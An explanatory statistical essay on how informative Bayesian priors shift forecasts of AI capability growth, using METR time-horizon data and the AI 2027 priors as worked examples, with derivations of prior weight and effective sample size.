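# Informative Priors on AI Capability Growth Rates and Their Weight When Data Are Few

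## Capability trends, milestone dates and what a prior adds

In AI forecasting, a prior on the growth rate is a probability distribution over how fast AI capabilities might be growing, which the forecaster sets before looking at the measurements. The prior is informative if it gives some growth rates much more probability than others, based on outside evidence such as spending on computing hardware or the history of other technologies. The forecaster then applies Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the measurements, and uses the result to estimate when the trend should reach a chosen level of capability.

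With a long series of measurements, the prior hardly affects the estimated milestone date. The series that matter for current AI systems are short, often a dozen points or fewer over two or three years, so a reasonable change of prior can move the estimate substantially.

### How a capability trend is made

The best-known capability trend uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI system works on them. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

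METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times each attempt. A task's human time is the geometric mean time of its successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's public data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and counted about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate instead.

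Each AI system then attempts the same tasks, usually six times each, and an automatic scorer records success or failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes, p is the probability that the AI system succeeds, and α and β are two numbers fitted for each system. At p = 1/2 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β). If α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, the horizon is 2^(4.2/0.6) = 2⁷ = 128 minutes. The system then has a 65% chance of success on a 64-minute task and a 35% chance on a 256-minute task, and its 80% horizon is only about 26 minutes.

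Each system now has one number. The last step is to plot the logarithm of that number against the system's release date and draw a straight line through the points, usually only those for systems that were state of the art at release:

log₂(horizon) = a + g × (release date) + error

A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the method estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the exponential pattern is an empirical finding rather than an assumption.

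All of this depends on whether tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI systems. METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, that human time strongly predicts whether an AI system succeeds. Nguyen and Fithian found the same overall, except that difficulty for AI systems barely rises with human time between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 (2023) had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and METR (2026) estimates an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. Roughly three of the doublings between those two models were in the easier range, but all doublings count equally in the straight-line trend.

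A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, does not depend on how long tasks take people. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They pooled 1,324 scores of 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks and fitted a capability for each system and a difficulty for each benchmark, so that a system scores 50% when the two are equal. This puts systems that never took the same test on one scale. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67; the published ECI uses different units. Nguyen and Fithian note that a unit has no meaning outside the scale. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, a year's rise of 0.55 units corresponds to a time horizon 7.6 times longer, or a doubling about every four months.

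### From growth rate to milestone date

The growth rate g is the slope of the fitted line, in doublings per year, so the doubling time is 12/g months. For example, a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) means 2.8 doublings a year, which makes the horizon about seven times as long each year.

The milestone date is the date at which the line reaches a chosen capability level M. If the line stands at H₀ on date t₀, then

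milestone date = t₀ + log₂(M / H₀) / g

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, has a horizon that METR estimates at 320 minutes. A milestone of 160 hours, or four working weeks, is 30 times as long, which is 4.9 doublings. At 2.8 doublings a year, reaching it from that starting point takes about 21 months, which puts the milestone in August 2027. Errors in the growth rate g have asymmetric effects because g is in the denominator. Half a doubling a year less delays the milestone by nearly five months, while half a doubling more brings it forward by about three.

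### How few points there are, and how far the rate has moved

In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of leading AI systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They also noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, pointed out that this second estimate was based on only six data points.

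On January 29, 2026, METR published a revision that enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The doubling times under the old and new suites are below, with growth rates converted from METR's figures.

| AI systems in the fit | Old suite: doubling time | Old suite: doublings per year | New suite: doubling time | New suite: doublings per year |
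|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 | 197 days | 1.9 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 2.2 | 131 days | 2.8 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 3.4 | 89 days | 4.1 |

METR still describes the long-run figure as 7 months, though 196 days is closer to six and a half. The new suite gives a little over four months for systems since 2023 and about three months for systems since 2024.

These numbers depend on the choice of tasks and, even more, on the starting year. Under the new suite, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower early estimates and higher late ones make the trend line steeper. Within the new suite, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 more than doubles the growth rate. In the example above, the 160-hour milestone falls in July 2028 at the long-run rate and in February 2027 at the rate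 since 2024.

A trend line that starts later has fewer data points. METR re-estimated only 14 AI systems on the new suite, 11 of them state of the art, and reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Two of the 14 are versions of GPT-4 from 2023, so the line since 2024 uses even fewer. METR gives no interval for that line. For the line since 2023 it gives an interval of 107 to 161 days, which it calculated by resampling tasks, task families and runs. It did not resample the AI systems, so the interval omits the uncertainty from which few systems companies happened to release, and when.

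Such luck can have a large effect. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. By January, METR's figure for the two years together was 109 days on the old suite. The methods may differ, but several new systems had also arrived in the meantime, and in a series this short each new point at the end can change the slope considerably.

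Errors in the human timings matter less for the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those timings through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. A systematic timing error of plausible size would, however, multiply or divide the horizons themselves by 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope, but it can still move the milestone date. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the 131-day rate.

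Evidence from 2026 has not settled the matter. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. On May 8, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. In METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The straight-line fit is also open to doubt, because Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that several accelerating curves also fit well, too many to pin down a precise growth rate.

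### Bayes' rule for the growth rate

Bayesian inference treats the growth rate as an unknown quantity with a probability distribution, and three terms describe how that distribution changes. The prior, p(g), is what the forecaster believed about g before the data. The likelihood, p(data | g), is how probable the measured horizons would be if the growth rate were g. The posterior, p(g | data), is the belief after combining the two. Bayes' rule connects them:

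p(g | data) = p(data | g) × p(g) / p(data)

The more probable a growth rate g makes the observed data, the more plausible it becomes. The denominator is the same for every g and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose only two growth rates are possible, 2 and 4 doublings a year, and the data are twice as probable under 4 as under 2. A forecaster who began with odds of three to one for the slower rate ends with odds of three to two for it, and an average growth rate of 2.8 doublings a year. A second forecaster, who used the same data and the same likelihoods but began with even odds, ends with odds of two to one for the faster rate, and an average of 3.3.

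### Why a fit without a prior still has one

Many published trend lines use no prior. They come from ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. This method gives the same slope as a Bayesian fit with a flat prior, which treats every growth rate as equally plausible.

To see why, assume that each log horizon scatters around the true line with normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. The likelihood of any line is then proportional to exp(−S / 2σ²), where S is its sum of squared distances, so the line with the smallest S is also the one with the highest likelihood. Now fix a slope g and let the height of the line adjust to fit as well as it can. The sum of squares becomes

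S(g) = S_min + (g − ĝ)² × Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where ĝ is the least-squares slope, tᵢ are the release dates and t̄ is their average. Put into the exponential, this makes the likelihood a bell curve in g, centred on ĝ, with variance σ² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)². Multiplying the curve by a flat prior (flat for the height of the line as well as the slope) means multiplying it by a constant, and the denominator in Bayes' rule cancels the constant. The posterior is the same bell curve, and its mean is the least-squares slope.

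Leaving out the prior therefore amounts to assuming, before seeing any data, that a doubling every week is as plausible as a doubling every six months, and that a shrinking horizon is as plausible as either. Hardly anyone who follows AI believes that. The assumption does little harm when there are many data points spread over years, because the bell curve is then so narrow that any sensible prior is nearly constant across it. With only a few releases from a year or two, the curve is wide, and growth rates that outside evidence could have made improbable keep a good share of the posterior.

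A flat prior still has advantages. Anyone with the same points and formula can reproduce the result, and nobody has to defend a subjective distribution. But the analyst must still choose which points to include. Fitting only the systems since 2024 assumes that the previous five years hold no information about the current growth rate, while fitting everything since 2019 assumes that the old and new systems follow the same line. With an informative prior, the analyst can give the older growth rate partial weight.

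Forecasters often make this compromise informally. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that any AI system would have by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster. Reaching 24 hours from 289 minutes, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 at the time, requires 2.1 doublings a year. That is about a sixth of the way from the long-run rate of 1.9 to the rate of 3.4 that the old suite gave for systems since 2024. Taking the recent rate at face value would have given a forecast of about 60 hours.

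Seven weeks later, Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR had meanwhile estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The forecasts of 24 and 60 hours use the same measurements and differ only in how much weight they give the older growth rate. Published forecasts rarely differ in only one way. Forecasters may also disagree about which horizon should count as the milestone, or about whether growth is superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that disagreement about superexponential growth can lead to "vastly different predictions". When two forecasters share the data but differ on the date, it is therefore usually hard to tell how much of the gap comes from their priors.

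## How much weight the prior gets, worked out step by step

The effect of a prior is easiest to see in an invented example where only the prior changes. The six-system example has AI systems released at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 years. The least-squares line through their log horizons has a slope of 3.43 doublings a year, or one doubling every 3.5 months. The log horizons scatter around the true line with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, and we assume for now that the forecaster knows this standard deviation exactly.

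These figures are close to real ones. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year (3.3 doublings), up from about threefold (1.6 doublings) before 2024. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) gave the usual error bars as a factor of about two in each direction. If one doubling either way covers 95% of the uncertainty, the standard deviation is about half a doubling.

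Two forecasters look at the six systems. Both centre their priors on 1.71 doublings a year, which is METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, but they differ in how sure they are:

- The tight prior has a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings a year. It puts 90% of its probability on doubling times between 5 and 11 months.
- The loose prior has a standard deviation of 1.2. Its 90% range runs from a slowly shrinking horizon to a doubling every 3.3 months.

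Real forecasters can fall between the two. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 had a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 289 minutes, the range from 15 to 40 hours implies growth of 1.5 to 2.8 doublings a year, or a standard deviation of just under 0.8 if the distribution was roughly normal. That spread also had to allow for measurement error, so Cotra's uncertainty about growth alone was smaller.

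### The weighting formula

It is convenient to measure dates from the middle of the series:

log₂(horizonᵢ) = a + g × (tᵢ − t̄) + errorᵢ

Here a is the level of the line at the average release date t̄, and g is the growth rate. With a flat prior on a and a known scatter σ, the likelihood of g is the bell curve from the previous section, centred on the least-squares slope ĝ with variance σ² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)². Its precision is one divided by that variance:

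P_data = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² / σ²

A normal prior with mean g₀ and standard deviation s₀ has precision P_prior = 1/s₀². Bayes' rule multiplies the two bell curves, so their exponents add:

−½ [P_prior × (g − g₀)² + P_data × (g − ĝ)²]

The sum of two quadratics in g is another quadratic, so the posterior is also a bell curve. It peaks where the derivative is zero, that is, where P_prior × (g − g₀) + P_data × (g − ĝ) = 0. Solving for g gives the posterior mean:

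posterior mean = (P_prior × g₀ + P_data × ĝ) / (P_prior + P_data)

The posterior precision is P_prior + P_data. The prior's weight is its share of that total, w = P_prior / (P_prior + P_data), and the posterior mean is w × g₀ + (1 − w) × ĝ. The individual horizons affect the result only through the fitted slope ĝ.

In the six-system example, the squared distances from the middle date are 0.25, 0.09, 0.01, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25, which add up to 0.70. Dividing this sum by the scatter variance, 0.25, gives a data precision of 2.8, or a standard error of 0.60 doublings a year. Together, the first and last systems supply 71% of this precision, and the middle two supply only 3%. If the last system's horizon were twice as long, the fitted slope would rise by 0.71 doublings a year.

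The tight prior has a precision of 1/0.4² = 6.25, so its weight is 6.25/9.05 = 69%. The posterior mean is 0.69 × 1.71 + 0.31 × 3.43 = 2.24 doublings a year. The loose prior's standard deviation is three times as large, which makes its precision nine times smaller, at 1/1.2² = 0.69. Its weight is therefore 20%, and the posterior mean is 3.09 doublings a year.

The formula gives the prior the same weight however far it is from the data. Under the tight prior, a growth rate of 3.43 or more had a probability of about 1 in 100,000. A forecaster who then sees a fitted slope of 3.43 might reasonably start to doubt the prior, but the calculation still takes a weighted average of the prior mean and the fitted slope, and the posterior is narrower than either the prior or the likelihood.

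The normal prior keeps the same weight however far the data are from its centre because its tails are thin. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) discusses the usual remedy, a Student-t prior, which is a bell curve with heavier tails. Its influence fades as the conflict with the data grows. Suppose we replace the tight prior with a Student-t that has the same centre, a scale of 0.4 and four degrees of freedom. Its share of the posterior mean is then 52% in the six-system example. If the fitted slope were twice as far from the prior's centre, that share would drop to 18%, while the normal prior's would still be 69%.

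### From growth rate to date

Now take a milestone 10 doublings above the line's level in the middle of the series. If that level is one hour, the milestone is 1,024 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. Reaching it takes 10/g years from the middle of the series.

| Prior on the growth rate | Prior weight | Posterior mean (doublings per year) | Doubling time | Years to milestone | 90% interval (years) |
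|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0% | 3.43 | 3.5 months | 2.9 | 2.3 to 4.1 |
| Loose (SD 1.2) | 20% | 3.09 | 3.9 months | 3.2 | 2.5 to 4.5 |
| Tight (SD 0.4) | 69% | 2.24 | 5.3 months | 4.5 | 3.6 to 5.9 |

The intervals come from the 5th and 95th percentiles of the growth rate. For example, with the flat prior these are 3.43 ± 1.645 × 0.60, or 2.45 and 4.41, and dividing 10 by each gives 4.1 and 2.3 years. The central dates are medians. The mean date does not exist, because a normal distribution gives a tiny probability to growth rates arbitrarily close to zero, where the milestone is arbitrarily far away.

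The two forecasters saw the same six systems, yet each prior's central date lies outside the other's 90% interval for the date. The tight prior gives a narrower interval than the flat prior for the growth rate but a wider one for the date, 2.3 years against 1.8. This is because the tight prior pulls the posterior towards slow growth rates, where a small difference in the rate moves the date a long way.

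These intervals leave out the uncertainty in the level of the line. In the middle of the series, that uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.5/√6 = 0.2 doublings, or about a month. Nearly all of the uncertainty in the date of a distant milestone comes from the slope.

The gap between the forecasts is proportional to the distance to the milestone, so a prior that barely affects next year's forecast can change a forecast for the 2030s by years. For a milestone 5 doublings away, the flat and tight priors give 1.5 and 2.2 years, a difference of nine months. At 10 doublings the difference is 18 months, and at 20 doublings it is more than three years (5.8 against 8.9).

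### How quickly more data reduce the prior's weight

If new systems keep arriving at the same spacing d, the sum of squared distances for n systems is

Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² = d² × n(n² − 1) / 12

which grows roughly as the cube of n. One factor of n comes from having more points. The other two come from the longer time span, because distances from the middle grow with n and the formula squares them. With d = 0.2 years and a scatter of 0.5 doublings, the prior's weight falls as follows.

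| Systems | Time span (years) | Data precision | Weight of tight prior | Weight of loose prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 89% | 46% |
| 6 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 69% | 20% |
| 8 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 48% | 9% |
| 11 | 2.0 | 17.6 | 26% | 4% |
| 16 | 3.0 | 54.4 | 10% | 1% |

About eight systems are enough to match the tight prior. After three years at this pace, the two forecasters would nearly agree.

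Most of this gain comes from waiting. Twelve systems spread evenly over 2.2 years give a data precision of 22.9, while twelve spread evenly over one year give only 4.7. Measuring more existing systems therefore helps much less than following the trend for longer.

Following the series for longer requires a measure that still works. METR added seven systems to its list between February and May 2026, but its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the list lacks Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the series ended in May with Claude Mythos. A forecaster's prior may therefore still carry a lot of weight when the series stops.

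METR's interval for the real trend since 2023 is 107 to 161 days per doubling, or 2.3 to 3.4 doublings a year, which implies a standard error of about 0.29. The data precision is therefore nearly 12, about four times that of the six-system example. The tight prior would still have about 35% of the weight.

### Why curvature takes much longer to measure

A straight line assumes that the growth rate is constant. To allow for acceleration, the forecaster can add a term c × (tᵢ − t̄)² to the line. The growth rate then changes by 2c doublings per year with each year that passes. With evenly spaced releases, the data precision for c is

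d⁴ × n(n² − 1)(n² − 4) / (180σ²)

This precision grows as the fifth power of n, faster than the precision for the slope, but it is very small when there are few systems. Six systems give a precision of 0.24, or a standard error of about 2 doublings per year squared. With six systems, a trend whose growth rate rises by four doublings per year over one year is hard to tell apart from a straight line.

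Suppose the forecaster's prior for c has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. With six systems, this prior has 94% of the weight, and with eight it has 79%. The data don't get more than half the weight until there are about eleven systems, after two years. By sixteen systems, the prior's weight has fallen to 10%.

The curvature c strongly affects when, or whether, the trend reaches the milestone. With a mid-series growth rate of 3.43, the trend reaches 10 doublings in about 2.2 years if c = 0.5, compared with 2.9 years if c = 0. If c = −0.5, it peaks at about 5.9 doublings and never reaches 10. Both nonzero values are one standard deviation from zero under the prior, and they are hard to tell apart with data from six systems.

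Curvature also makes the current growth rate much harder to estimate. The slope at the end of the one-year series is g + c, so with a flat prior on c its standard error is 2.1 doublings a year, compared with 0.6 for a straight line. Fitting a straight line amounts to using a prior that fixes c at zero. METR notes that in one forecast, changing a single parameter for the shape of future growth can move the predicted date of an AI system that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

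### When the forecaster does not know the scatter

So far we have assumed that the forecaster knows the scatter is 0.5 doublings. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate it from the same six points. Fitting a line uses two degrees of freedom, one for the level and one for the slope, which leaves four for estimating the scatter. If the estimate is 0.5, the 95% interval for the true value runs from 0.30 to 1.44.

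The prior weight is poorly determined too, because the data precision depends on the square of the scatter. The tight prior has 44% of the weight if the scatter is 0.30 and 95% if it is 1.44. A full Bayesian calculation averages over the possible values of the scatter, which gives the growth rate's distribution heavier tails. Even with a flat prior on the slope and the usual vague prior on the scatter, the 90% interval for the milestone widens from 2.3–4.1 years to 2.1–4.6.

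The scatter is also larger for the newest systems, which succeed at most of the tasks, leaving only a few hard ones to pin down their horizons. In late 2025, *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading systems, few enough that one or two extra successes would lengthen a horizon considerably. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. On the log scale, that is a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, is slightly wider.

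In a short series, the newest and oldest systems influence the estimated slope most. If the newest of the six systems has a scatter of 0.93 instead of 0.5, and the forecaster weights the points accordingly, the data precision drops from 2.8 to 2.0 and the tight prior's weight rises from 69% to 76%.

### When the systems share errors

The formula treats the six errors as independent. But real time horizons come from one set of tasks, so a badly chosen or badly timed task affects many systems at once. Repeating each task does not fix this. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so six runs on those tasks give little more information than one.

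An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor has little effect, since it doesn't change the slope. For example, ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its timings, makes the horizons 28–47% longer. That is about half a doubling, which would move the milestone by two months or less at 3.43 doublings a year.

Errors that grow with task length are worse because newer systems have longer horizons, so these errors change the slope of the line. Most of METR's longer tasks have estimated rather than measured human completion times. METR acknowledges that if those estimates are systematically too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much growth accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR's stronger human testers took the harder tasks. This could change the doubling time, but it could not be tested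 with the available data.

Adding more systems does not average out such a tilt, because they all take the same tasks. If the shared tilt has a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings a year, slightly under 10% of the fitted slope, the variance of the fitted slope is σ²/Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² + 0.3². Additional systems shrink only the first term, so the data precision cannot exceed 1/0.3² = 11.1, and the tight prior keeps at least 36% of the weight however long the series becomes.

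Shared errors can also make a dataset look bigger than it is. If each of the six systems had a sister version, released on the same day with exactly the same error, the dataset would have twelve points but no new information. A forecaster who treated the points as independent would double the data precision to 5.6 and give the tight prior 53% of the weight instead of 69%. *The Effective Sample Size* (Berger, Bayarri and Pericchi, 2014) points out that sample size is not well defined when observations are not independent, and proposes a definition that works for fairly general linear models.

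### When the growth rate itself drifts

The last assumption is that a single growth rate holds throughout. METR's estimates make this doubtful. The 95% interval for the long-run doubling time, as quoted in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is 162 to 223 days. It does not overlap with the interval for the period since 2023, which is 107 to 161 days, even though the longer period contains most of the shorter one. The paper uses the faster rate because that rate better matches the period in which people have used frontier AI systems for research.

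ryan_greenblatt gave a similar picture in August 2025, with a historical doubling time of about 210 days and shorter ones for 2024 and 2025. The rate may also fall again. *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly.

If the growth rate drifts, data become less informative about the current rate as they age. Suppose the rate in the six-system example drifts at random, typically changing by 0.5 doublings a year over the course of a year. A least-squares line estimates an average of past growth rates, but the forecaster wants the latest one. With one year of data, the estimate of the current rate has a typical error of 0.67 doublings a year. The error falls to 0.49 with two years of data, then rises to 0.68 with five because the line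 averages over too much history.

Giving recent systems more weight can reduce the error, but even the best weighting cannot bring it below about 0.46. The cube law no longer holds, and lengthening the series eventually adds almost no information about the current rate. If the tight prior rested on outside evidence about growth today, such as current spending on computing hardware, it would keep about 57% of the weight no matter how long the series ran.

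A short series also gives little information about how fast the growth rate drifts, so a forecaster who picks a starting year for the trend line is partly guessing the speed of that drift.

### Prior effective sample size

A prior's effective sample size is the number of observations the prior is worth. It tells most readers how strong the prior is more directly than a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings a year does. Morita, Thall and Müller (2008) defined it generally in *Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior*, for use in medical statistics, where trials are small and priors often come from earlier patients. For a dataset of 10 observations, they consider a prior worth one observation reasonable, whereas a prior worth 20 would dominate the result.

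Their method starts from an extremely vague prior with the same mean as the real one. It then adds m imaginary observations and uses the second derivative of the log density to measure how sharply peaked the resulting posterior is. The effective sample size is the m at which the posterior is about as sharply peaked as the real prior. For estimating the mean of normal data with known variance, this is the variance of the data divided by the variance of the prior.

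How much an observation adds to an estimate of a growth rate also depends on its date. The six systems have a total data precision of 2.8, or 0.467 each on average. The tight prior, with a precision of 6.25, therefore counts as much as 13.4 systems released over the same year, and the loose prior counts as much as 1.5. The tight prior's weight is 13.4 / (13.4 + 6), or 69%, and the loose prior's is 1.5 / (1.5 + 6), or 20%.

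Earlier, however, about eight systems were enough to match the tight prior. Those eight were spread over 1.4 years, and each system is more informative about the slope when the span is longer. An effective sample size for a growth rate therefore means little unless the forecaster also states the period the imaginary systems span.

The prior's weight also depends on the scatter. If the scatter in the six-system example were 1.0 instead of 0.5, each system would provide a quarter as much information, and the same tight prior would be worth 54 systems. In *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies*, a prior for how well a Crohn's disease drug works compared with a placebo is worth 5 patients if the scatter is 3.5 and 22 if it is 8.

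When a model has several unknowns, a single number for the prior's weight can hide large differences between them. Morita and colleagues describe a trial of two cancer drugs given together, in which the full prior was worth only 1.5 patients, although the priors for the individual drugs were worth 547 and 757 patients and the prior for their interaction was worth 0.01. It therefore makes sense to give separate numbers for the level, slope and curvature of a capability trend. In the six-system example, the prior on the level is worth nothing, while the prior on the slope may be worth more than all the data.

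*Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data* deals with clinical trials in which patients return for several visits. If the question concerns a later visit for which there are no data yet, the number of patients no longer gives the effective sample size of the data. Similarly, the number of AI systems measured doesn't give the effective sample size for a milestone date, because that date is extrapolated beyond the period the data cover.

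For priors that are not normal, different methods can give quite different effective sample sizes. Neuenschwander and colleagues compared several methods on a Student-t prior with four degrees of freedom, in a case where a normal prior of the same scale would be worth 100 observations. They got 50, 71 or 125, depending on the method. They also tested an equal mixture of two bell curves, which a forecaster might use to cover a slow and a fast scenario. The two curves overlap so much that the mixture has a single, flat-topped peak. The method of Morita and colleagues gave this prior an effective sample size of zero because it uses only the curvature at the mean, where the peak is flat. Other methods gave 12.5 and 13.7.

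Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed a consistency test for choosing among the methods, which a method passes if collecting N more observations raises the effective sample size by exactly N on average. Only their own method, which averages the curvature over the whole prior, passed in the cases they studied. *What is your Prior Worth?* (2026) extended the test to statistical models of networks with many parameters and showed that three of five methods pass it exactly for the priors it examined. For a normal prior on a growth rate with known scatter, the main methods give the same effective sample size.

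Morita and colleagues suggest showing the number to the expert who supplied the prior. If a doctor's prior is worth 547 patients, but the earlier trials behind it had only about 100 each, the doctor has reason to reconsider. A forecaster who picked a standard deviation of 0.4 because it seemed cautious can do the same check by asking whether the outside evidence is worth more than 13 newly measured AI systems.

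## Priors that say more than their authors intended

A forecaster with little outside evidence may want a neutral prior, such as a flat one over a sensible range. The range might be doubling times from 2 to 12 months, which is the same as growth rates from 6 down to 1 doublings a year. The forecaster still has to decide whether the prior is flat in doubling time or in growth rate, and the choice has a large effect.

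| Prior flat in | Chance of a doubling time under 4 months | Median doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 20% | 7.0 months |
| Logarithm of doubling time | 39% | 4.9 months |
| Growth rate (doublings per year) | 60% | 3.4 months |
| Yearly growth factor (2 to 64 times) | 90% | 2.4 months |

All four priors cover the same range, and a forecaster could describe any of them as having no opinion within it.

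### Changing from one quantity to another

The differences come from the rule for re-expressing a probability density. A small interval of growth rates must have the same probability as the matching interval of doubling times. Since g = 12/T, a small change in T changes g by 12/T² times as much, so

p_T(T) = p_g(12/T) × 12/T²

A prior that is flat in the growth rate g between 1 and 6 doublings per year has density 1/5 over that range. The doubling time in months, T = 12/g, then has density 2.4/T², which is 36 times as high at 2 months as at 12. The prior probability of a doubling time between 2 and 4 months is therefore 2.4 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 60%.

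A prior that is flat in the logarithm of the doubling time is also flat in the logarithm of the growth rate, because log g = log 12 − log T. Forecasters therefore get the same answer whichever quantity they use. That answer still depends on the range they choose. If the upper limit is 24 months instead of 12, the chance of a doubling time under 4 months falls from 39% to 28%.

With enough data, the choice of flat prior stops mattering. In the six-system example, the posterior mean is 3.4 doublings a year if the prior is flat in the growth rate, 3.3 if it is flat in its logarithm and 3.2 if it is flat in the doubling time. With only four systems and the same fitted slope, the means are 3.4, 3.1 and 2.7. At those rates, 10 doublings take 2.9, 3.2 and 3.7 years, so the choice among three "neutral" priors changes the estimate by up to ten months.

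### The log-normal priors in AI 2027

AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, came with a forecast of when AI systems would outdo the best human programmers. One version of the forecast put log-normal priors on doubling times, which means that the logarithm of the doubling time has a normal distribution. The first prior had an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. The second applied once AI systems had mastered RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, and ran from 0.5 to 18 months. (The forecast also assumed that doublings get shorter over time, which is a separate issue.)

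A critic objected that a log-normal prior greatly exaggerates the chance of extremely short doubling times, and preferred an inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance. One of the forecasters replied that the two curves looked very similar when plotted. The critic then limited the objection to the forecasters' second prior, arguing that its width was causing the fast forecasts.

For the first prior, the reply is right. The log-normal gives a 4.2% chance of a doubling time under two months and the inverse Gaussian 4.1%. Under one month the log-normal's chance is nearly three times as large, but both are below 0.1%. The second prior has a mean of 8.0 months and a standard deviation of 19.6, and here the two distributions do differ:

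| Doubling time under | Log-normal | Inverse Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 months (3 days) | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 0.25 months | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.5 months | 10% | 12% |
| 1 month | 22% | 29% |
| 2 months | 39% | 49% |
| 3 months | 50% | 59% |

The log-normal has the heavier tail only for doubling times below about 11 days. The inverse Gaussian gives a higher chance of a doubling time under one, two or three months, so switching to it would make most of the fast scenarios more likely. The average growth rate would stay at 10.6 doublings a year, because the mean of 1/T is (mean² + variance) / mean³ for both distributions.

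The inverse Gaussian describes the time a randomly fluctuating process with a steady upward drift takes to reach a given level, so it naturally describes how long one doubling takes when the underlying growth rate is known. The forecast's main uncertainty, however, was about the growth rate itself, and the argument for using an inverse Gaussian there is much weaker.

The complaint about width is better supported. Going from the first prior to the second lowers the median doubling time from 4.7 to 3.0 months and cuts the 10th percentile to a fifth, even though the mean rises from 5.4 to 8.0 months, which looks like a slowdown. A forecaster who widens a log-normal prior to express more uncertainty may not notice how much probability this moves to doublings every couple of weeks. Under the second prior, the mean doubling time corresponds to 1.5 doublings a year, a seventh of the mean growth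 rate.

### The precedent from climate science

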